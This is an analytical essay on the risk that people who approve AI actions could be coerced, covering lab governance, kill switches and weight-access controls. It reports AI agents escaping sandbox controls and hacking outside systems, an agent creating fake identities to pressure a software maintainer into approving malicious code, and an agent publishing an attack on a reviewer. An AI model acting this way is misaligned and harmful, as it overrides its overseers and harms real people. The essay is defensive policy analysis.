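It would be hard to keep a strange decision quiet at Anthropic. At least 200 employees receive the final Risk Report without redactions. Staff can report suspected violations of the policy anonymously, and if a complaint concerns the scaling officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Employees who read the Risk Report could spot a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence. They would find it much harder to tell whether a close call was coerced, because the report gives the reasoning but not the circumstances in which someone signed it.

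The chief executive and the scaling officer can't loosen the policy on their own either. They can propose changes, but the board must approve them after consulting the trust. Changing the rule on who decides therefore takes more people than making an ordinary decision under it.

### Vetoes over training runs

OpenAI has proposed stricter control over training than its 2025 framework requires for deployment. In September 2026 it published early guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to go ahead. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI wants developers to write documents of this kind before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. It concedes that these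 documents can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation.

IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposes having several senior managers review each safety case and letting any one of them veto the training run. The reviewers would include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take this into account.

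With three such reviewers, an unsafe run can start only if no reviewer objects, while one objection can block a safe run. This imbalance is sensible because wrongly blocking a run mostly wastes time and money. The protection also depends on whether silence counts as agreement. If every reviewer has to sign, a missing signature stops the run, but if the run goes ahead unless someone objects, a reviewer who is ill, absent or frightened has in effect agreed to it.

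OpenAI is already putting the recommendations into practice and expects to adjust them. They leave the chief executive with the final say over deployment, so for now a research manager may have firmer authority to stop a model's training than the Safety Advisory Group has to stop its release.

### Stopping a model that is already running

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping research jobs, which it describes in *Control Room*.

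An automated monitor checks a model's reasoning and actions. Depending on the risk, it alerts staff or automatically pauses the job by sending the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the computers running the model check whether the job still has permission and reject the request if it doesn't. The pause can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because those computers briefly keep recent permissions in memory. OpenAI is trying to remove that delay.

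According to 凤凰网, the system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and if it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, those jobs can't get any output until it is working again. It works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program.

The monitor can pause a job by itself, so a stop doesn't always depend on a person being willing and able to order it. The more sensitive human decision is whether to let the job start again. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company paused research workloads in August and reviewed each one before restarting it. The press accounts of Control Room don't identify who can order a halt or clear a job to resume.

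People can take a long time to stop an AI agent even when the monitoring works. On 20 September, an agent in training found a badly configured internet service and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor noticed within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. If they spent most of that time working out what was happening, a 35-second switch would have saved little time.

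OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It used the time to investigate and add two independent layers of blocking.

The delay is odd because, according to eWeek, OpenAI had said in August that it would halt a flagged process if staff couldn't clear the alert within 30 minutes. Perhaps the rule didn't yet cover that job, or the reviewers thought they had it under control. The September guidelines include a similar rule, under which a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

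With a deadline like this, the run stops if nobody responds, so keeping the reviewer away from a computer doesn't help anyone who wants the run to continue. But acknowledging an alert is much easier than resolving it. On 20 September somebody was looking at the alert after three minutes, which would meet almost any deadline for acknowledging it. A deadline for resolving the problem, like the one in August, would have been more useful.

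US federal authorities may also gain the power to halt AI models under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill proposed in July 2026 and described in Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The bill would add people outside the company who could stop a model but not release one.

### Access to model weights

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists multi-party approval among the controls on access to the weights of unreleased models, along with encryption, continuous monitoring and detailed logs. It doesn't give the number of approvers or their names, so outsiders can't judge how strong the rule is, though publishing the names could put the approvers at risk.

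Anthropic appears to have a similar rule. AI for Less Suffering, a third-party site, quotes the company's plan for its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections for more dangerous models. Under a heading about access to model weights, the plan calls for "multi-party authorization and mandatory code review". "Multi-party" must mean at least two people. This is second-hand evidence of what Anthropic planned, but the current policy commits the company to keeping its ASL-3 protections or improving on them.

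This approval differs from the others mainly because the company may be unable to reverse it. OpenAI can halt a job on its own computers in 35 seconds, but it can't stop a copy running on somebody else's. Logs would help it find out who approved the access, but they wouldn't prevent the copy from being used or show whether the approvers had acted freely.

Requiring two people also protects less if they share an office, a manager or a home, as the bank cases showed.

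### Approving what an agent does next

The most common approvers are probably ordinary employees who use AI agents at work. The *Preparedness Framework* lists, as one possible safeguard against a misaligned model, a system that requires a person to approve an agent's actions, either every time or when a monitor raises a concern. It suggests testing this safeguard by checking whether people with the relevant expertise reliably understand the monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. Someone who clicks "approve" without understanding the request would fail that test, whether or not anyone had threatened them.

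OpenAI generally expects employees who use Codex, its coding assistant, to turn on Auto-Review, which looks for potentially dangerous operations and sends them back to the user. An engineer might therefore act as an approver several times in an afternoon without thinking of it as a security role.

The consequences of an approval vary widely, depending on what the agent has permission to do. A colleague can restore deleted code from a backup, but can't recall a confidential file that has gone to a stranger. OpenAI monitors all internal use of its frontier models and looks especially hard for data leaving the company. The monitor examines the action as well as the conversation that led to it, so an action that an employee approved under threat could still set off an alert.

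| Approval | Who has to agree | Are they publicly known? | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of an OpenAI model | The chief executive or one designated person (2025 rules) | The chief executive is; a designated person may not be | It can withdraw the model, but not the harm already done |
| Anthropic's Risk Report and plans that depend on it | The chief executive and the scaling officer, plus the board and trust in some cases | Yes, at least by office | It can change or withdraw the plans, with the same limit |
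| An OpenAI frontier training run | Several senior managers, each with a veto (2026 guidelines) | By job title | Yes, it can stop the run |
| Access to OpenAI's unreleased weights | More than one person; number not given | No | Not once a copy has left |
| A risky action by a coding agent at OpenAI | Usually the employee using it | No | Depends on the action |

AI Productivity reported in 2024 that Anthropic had put a new person in charge of enforcing its policy, and the company announced the appointment publicly. Companies therefore can't realistically protect people in the most senior roles by keeping their names secret. But the people who approve access to model weights can do their job without the public learning who they are.

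### Human oversight under European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and policing. Makers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, ignore or override an output, and stop the system. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect.

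It is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a watch list. An organization using one may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately checked and confirmed it. Their confirmation allows action against a particular person, such as a police stop. Officers can let the person go afterward, but that doesn't make up for a wrongful arrest.

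European or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A waiver removes the second check in some of the settings where a false match could do the most damage. The two-person requirement mainly protects against mistakes, but it also stops an official under pressure from confirming a match alone.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for systems of this kind until December 2027 at the latest.

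### How the laboratories plan for compromised insiders

The insider-threat entry in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists screening and training employees and contractors, watching for unusual activity, and restricting what models can do and where they can send data. It doesn't mention employees who have been threatened. The framework's physical security measures cover the buildings that house the computers, not the homes of the people who can approve access to those computers. OpenAI calls the list incomplete, so it may well protect its staff in ways it doesn't publish.

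Screening is as weak against hostage-taking here as it is at nuclear sites. Watching for unusual activity is more promising, because a coerced employee may ask for access at a strange hour or for no clear reason.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard has always excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it is meant to stop, and the company later widened the group of excluded insiders. A state could compromise an employee by paying, persuading or threatening them. Anthropic doesn't claim that this level of security would stop such people, but the exclusion doesn't mean that it ignores them.

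Its recommendations for more advanced AI are much more demanding. They apply once models can replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or once AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. At that point, Anthropic argues, even malicious employees with the highest level of access shouldn't be able to use the company's models to cause a catastrophe. Developers would probably need controls that bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO".

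Anthropic wrote this recommendation with malice in mind, but a control that stops a chief executive from misusing a model should work just as well when someone is coercing the chief executive. The control doesn't depend on the company knowing who is honest, or on anyone sending a duress signal while a hostage is in danger.

Anthropic's own commitments for that stage include plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by people or models. If the analysis runs continuously, it could expose an unusual approval within minutes, although the policy doesn't set a time limit. Binding the chief executive is one of the industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following unilaterally.

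## How far the bank and crypto cases apply to AI approvers

A cashier can walk to the vault and a cryptocurrency holder can open a wallet at any time, but most approvers of AI actions can only accept or reject what the AI system proposes. An attacker who threatens an approver therefore also needs the right request to be waiting for a decision. This makes coercion less useful to an outsider than to someone who already controls the requests, such as a dishonest colleague, a hacker or the AI system itself.

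The bank and crypto cases suggest five questions for judging how exposed an approver is. The table applies them to the bank and crypto victims and to three invented approvers: a finance manager who confirms an AI agent's payments, a laboratory official who can release a model or its weights, and a military officer who approves targets suggested by an AI system.

| Question | Crypto holder | Bank key holder | Finance manager | Laboratory official | Targeting officer |
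|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can attackers identify and reach the person? | Often, through leaks and social media | Yes, by watching the branch | Yes, from a networking site | Yes for top officials, less easily for others | With difficulty, except at home |
| How much does one approval release? | Possibly a whole fortune | A vault's cash, often with a colleague's help | One payment, up to a limit | A model, or a full copy of its weights | One strike |
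| Can anyone undo it? | Rarely | Rarely, once the cash has gone | Sometimes, if the bank hears quickly | A release, partly; a copy, no | No |
| How long before others notice? | Often not until the victim is free | Often hours | Hours to weeks | Minutes for a release, perhaps days for a copy | The strike at once, the coercion perhaps never |
| Can attackers tell whether the person obeyed? | Within minutes | At the handover | When the money arrives | At once for a release, after testing for a copy | Only partly |

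### A finance manager who confirms payments

Suppose an AI agent at an importing company pays suppliers' invoices of up to $20,000 by itself. A finance manager approves anything larger, alone up to $500,000 and with a director above that. She resembles a bank key holder in most ways, since the money is her employer's, colleagues check the accounts, and the company can change how much she can release.

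If attackers succeeded against her 26% of the time, as they did in wrench attacks in early 2026, and always got the full $500,000, they could expect about $130,000 per attempt. That is close to the average for wrench attacks, excluding the Sillytuna theft. Lowering her limit to $50,000 would cut the figure to $13,000, which would hardly pay for a crew. The limit would have to apply to each day's total, or attackers could make her confirm ten payments of $50,000 in a row.

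The attackers would also need the agent to propose a payment to an account they control. They might get a false invoice into the system, but if it was convincing enough to pass the agent's checks, the manager might approve it without being threatened. Threatening her would help the attackers mainly if the company's checks would catch the invoice and she had the authority to override them. The company can remove that authority more easily than it can protect her home.

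### A laboratory official who releases a model or its weights

A public release would be an odd demand for a hostage-taker to make. The attackers would know at once that the official had obeyed, but everyone else would see the release too, including employees who weren't expecting it, and the company could withdraw the model within hours. The attackers would gain only if they were ready to use the model in that time. That is possible, since OpenAI believes its Astra model can break into many well-protected systems.

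More selective access would change the answers. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration wanted OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with separate approval for each customer. Under such a system, a forced approval would let in only one customer. But the public wouldn't see it, and a false customer might look much like the real ones, so the attackers could keep their access longer than after a forced public launch.

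It also matters whether anyone else has to agree beforehand. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group concerned with OpenAI's corporate structure, writes that a board committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. Coercing the chief executive isn't enough if the committee must agree before a release, but if it can only step in afterward, a coerced release can go ahead until its members find out and act.

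A copy of the weights is more like bitcoin, because the company can't get it back. But a thief can't spend weights like money, and needs either the computers and skill to run a large model or a buyer who has both. A frightened official might also hand over an older model, and captors without expertise might not notice until they could no longer threaten the official. Needing a second person's consent makes the official more like a bank key holder, at least if that person works somewhere else and isn't under the same threat.

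Attackers may be able to get a laboratory's secrets without an approval. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that part of a laboratory's know-how is in its employees' heads, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of it. A researcher who reveals a secret under threat doesn't need a colleague to sign off and leaves no entry in an access log. The laboratory also can't undo the disclosure once a rival knows how it trains its models, whereas a bank can change a vault's combination after a robbery.

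### An officer who approves targets

Suppose an officer reviews 50 suggested targets a week and normally rejects ten. The officer works on a guarded base, and the army doesn't publish the names of people in the role. The officer's family lives in an ordinary house, as did the family of the Belgian nuclear researcher whom suspected terrorists filmed.

A forced approval would resemble a proxy bomb more than a payment, since it could kill people and nobody could reverse it. But it would be hard to arrange, because the system would have to suggest the target the attackers wanted, and a lawyer or commander might also review it.

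An enemy might find it more useful to force a refusal than an approval. A robber gains nothing from a closed vault, but an armed group gains if an officer rejects a strike on its commander. The number of rejections would normally vary by about three from week to week, so one more would not stand out. However, the attackers couldn't be sure that the officer had obeyed, because a strike would also not come if the system never suggested the target.

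Dual control makes refusals easier to force. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance of getting control of any one officer, independently of the others. If two officers must approve each strike, the attackers' chance of forcing an approval falls to 0.25%, but their chance of forcing a refusal rises to almost 10%, because either officer can block the strike. Banks never had to worry much about this, since a vault that stays shut for a day costs them little. An army could send a rejected target to another officer for review, which would restore some protection against forced refusals but give attackers a second chance to force an approval.

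The targeting officer is therefore not much like a crypto holder or a bank key holder, and the success rates of bank robbers and crypto gangs are almost no guide to how often such an officer would give in.

### Who might coerce an approver

Criminals after money would mostly be interested in people like the finance manager. These criminals know how to use a bank transfer, and they can expect to keep the money if they move it quickly. A gang might take a hostage to get model weights if it already had a buyer, but otherwise it couldn't use them.

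States have more use for weights and for control over targeting, and more ways to get them. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a report that the security company wrote with RAND. The report identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. The law firm Hogan Lovells puts extortion in the same category as bribes and insider threats. All three may lead to the same theft, but a state can use threats to coerce an employee who would refuse any bribe.

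A state might be able to threaten an approver without sending anyone abroad if the approver's parents live in its territory, where its own police can arrest them. The approver's employer may never hear about it, and police in the approver's country may have no kidnapping to investigate. The bank and crypto cases are a poor guide to this threat because those attackers had to hide from the authorities.

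People inside an organization could also coerce an approver to gain power. A senior manager who wants a safety reviewer to drop an objection may be able to threaten the reviewer's job, so violence would usually be unnecessary and very risky. An insider who did hire a crew would already know whose consent was needed and could often choose when to submit the request. The Belfast gang needed similar information about the staff rota.

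### An AI system acting through hired people

Some French crews knew their organizer only by a screen name. A crew like that might not be able to tell whether its instructions came from a person or software. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that AI agents could soon organize physical crimes by hiring people, some of whom wouldn't know what they were helping with. To coerce an approver this way, an AI system would need a motive, money, a way to recruit people remotely, and people willing to make or carry out the threat.

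An ordinary task could give an AI agent a motive to coerce someone whose refusal is blocking it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test in 10 of the 122 runs and took action against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project, which required a reviewer's approval. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

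This is the best evidence so far that an AI agent may treat an approver as an obstacle and put pressure on that person without anyone telling it to. But the pressure was deception, and the test was unusual. AISI had switched off some safety filters and allowed internet access, and a mistake in the instructions made some agents believe they couldn't solve the challenge within its limits. AISI also doesn't know how far the agent understood that the people were real.

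In an earlier case, outside a test, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack in February 2026 on a man who had rejected its code for a widely used software library. He wrote in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the changes. The agent later apologized, and its operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack. The man thought there was a 75% chance that the agent had acted without instructions, a 20% chance that its operator had directed it and a 5% chance that a human had only pretended to be an AI.

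AI models have also used blackmail in tests. But threatening a reviewer's child is far more extreme than attacking a reviewer's reputation, and these cases can't show how likely a model is to go that far.

Money looks like a smaller obstacle. French crews have worked for sums that a small business could afford, and some businesses already let AI agents spend money. RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, says its projects for learning how agents hire workers and pay for things include an AI-managed laundromat. Krook also cites an agent built by Alibaba that started mining cryptocurrency during training without being asked. It isn't clear how much the agent earned, if anything.

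Remote recruitment is possible too. The marketplace RentAHuman opened on 1 February 2026 and was soon approaching 600,000 registered workers, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. It now advertises more than 787,000 profiles and holds payments in escrow, so workers don't have to trust an unknown employer.

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined all 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on 20 February. At least 99 were posted through software instead of the ordinary web page. This doesn't prove that an AI agent decided to post them, because people can use the same software. Workers had almost no way of knowing whether an AI agent had posted a task, since the site's records labeled the employer "human" for 300 of the 303. The median pay was $25 per worker.

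The researchers found six kinds of abuse, none of them violent, including account fraud, impersonation and gathering information about places or people. One task did ask workers to find a named person in San Francisco and contact them in person, though the researchers don't explain why. They wrote simple screening rules that caught 51 abusive tasks and wrongly flagged one harmless one. The site could therefore have blocked most of the obvious abuse with little effort, but people who disguised their purpose would have been harder to stop.

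It is much less clear that an AI system could find people on such a site willing to coerce someone. Employers had filled only 0.8% of the places on offer according to the study's table, or 2.4% according to its text. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter earned nothing. The site may work better now, but in its first weeks it was a poor way to get even legal jobs done.

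Krook expects organizers to get around a lack of willing criminals by dividing a crime into harmless-looking jobs. English law treats a person who unknowingly carries out part of a crime as an "innocent agent", who isn't guilty of it. Dividing the work this way could cover some of the preparation for a hostage-taking but not all of the crime, because at least one person must knowingly make a threat. That person would be guilty even if the organizer was software that no court could prosecute.

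The French crews are better evidence that an organizer could find such people. There is no obvious reason those recruits would have refused if the messages had come from an AI system that paid as reliably. But they might have cheated it, perhaps by taking an advance and disappearing, since it couldn't easily send someone after them.

An AI system coercing the approver of its own actions would have two advantages over a gang. It could submit the request itself, and it would know immediately whether the approver had consented. Prison would not deter it, although it might still avoid behavior likely to get it shut down. Its main weakness is that it would have to plan, spend and send messages on computers that its developer may be monitoring. Monitoring is incomplete protection, however. AISI took up to three days to notice its agents' misconduct, and did so only when unusual network traffic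 set off an alert.

As of early December 2026, no AI system was publicly known to have organized physical coercion. There is evidence for each of the four steps separately, but nobody has shown an AI system taking them together. Police could miss such a case if they caught only the crew, but nothing in the French investigations points to one, and the alleged organizer whom Morocco convicted was a 24-year-old man. There may be no systematic record even of milder cases. In mid-November, the researcher Matias (2026) was still asking publicly whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation.

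### Whether attackers would choose coercion

Deception, bribery or hacking will often be easier than taking a hostage. An attacker who fools an approver doesn't need a crew or a hiding place, and the approver may not realize for weeks that anything went wrong. The agent in the AISI case used fake identities, which took almost no effort. An attacker has 38 routes to a set of weights, and little reason to start with one that could bring 25 years in prison.

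But the easiest method changes as defenses improve, as it did for Ireland's armed robbers. A company that trains its approvers to spot fraud, pays them well and secures its computers makes deception, bribery and hacking harder, but does little to stop someone from threatening the approvers' families. The Irish figures also suggest that most attackers would give up instead of switching to kidnapping. Better security against the easier methods is therefore still worth having, though coercion may make up a larger share of the attacks that remain.

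Another reason for doubt is that no approver is publicly known to have been physically coerced over an AI approval. This is evidence that the risk isn't very high, but few people have held valuable approvals for long. If 500 people worldwide had each held them for two years, the absence of cases in those 1,000 person-years would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with a yearly risk of up to about 1 in 330. The estimates for well-known crypto executives ranged from 1 in 18 to 1 in 750, so on these assumptions approvers probably face less danger than the high end of that range, but their risk could be as high as the low end. The figure of 500 is invented, and the calculation assumes that every case would have become public, which is doubtful if a state was responsible.

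Most approvals, such as letting a coding agent rename a file, are also worth too little to motivate a kidnapping. Attackers would look for the few exceptions, and some of these may be hard to recognize. An employee who lets an agent stop asking permission for a whole class of actions may see this as a way to avoid interruptions, but is in effect approving everything the agent does in that class from then on. If each action could cost $2,000 and the agent takes 300 before anyone reviews its permissions, that one approval puts $600,000 at risk.

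Logs and colleagues may expose a forced decision, but this helps only if someone can still prevent the damage. A bank can recall a suspicious payment if it finds out within hours, but a laboratory that discovers a copied set of weights that quickly may already be too late. It could gain time by making such copies slow to complete. Like the footage of Chris Ward in Belfast, logs also show what a person did but not why.

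Colleagues can do better than logs if they know what to look for and have the authority to act. The maintainer in the AISI case refused despite the pressure, but it would be wrong to expect the same from people under physical threat. The maintainer risked an argument online, while the bank staff at College Green had seen a photograph of hostages at gunpoint.

### Removing the approver or limiting the approval

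Removing human approval of an AI system's actions would leave attackers no reason to coerce an approver, but it would also let the system take any action that an approver would have refused. If the system itself is the likely coercer, it could then take those actions without coercing anyone.

Removing approvers also leaves authorization power with whoever decides what the system may do by itself. At the importing company, the person who could raise the agent's $20,000 limit to $20 million would be a far better target than the finance manager.

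For trivial actions, a company may be right to stop asking for approval, because people who approve hundreds of requests a day stop reading them. The risk of coercion has little to do with that choice. For valuable actions, the bank cases support keeping the approver and reducing what one person can release quickly. A daily limit would protect the finance manager. Access to model weights could require a delay and the consent of a second person in another city. Neither measure would suit the targeting officer, who may have only minutes to decide, and an enemy may want the officer to refuse.

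A delay can still put the approver's family in more danger if attackers don't know about it beforehand. AI laboratories can publicize a delay more safely than cryptocurrency holders can, because everyone already knows that a leading laboratory has valuable weights. A laboratory can announce that no single person can release the weights and that nobody can shorten the wait, without naming the approvers.
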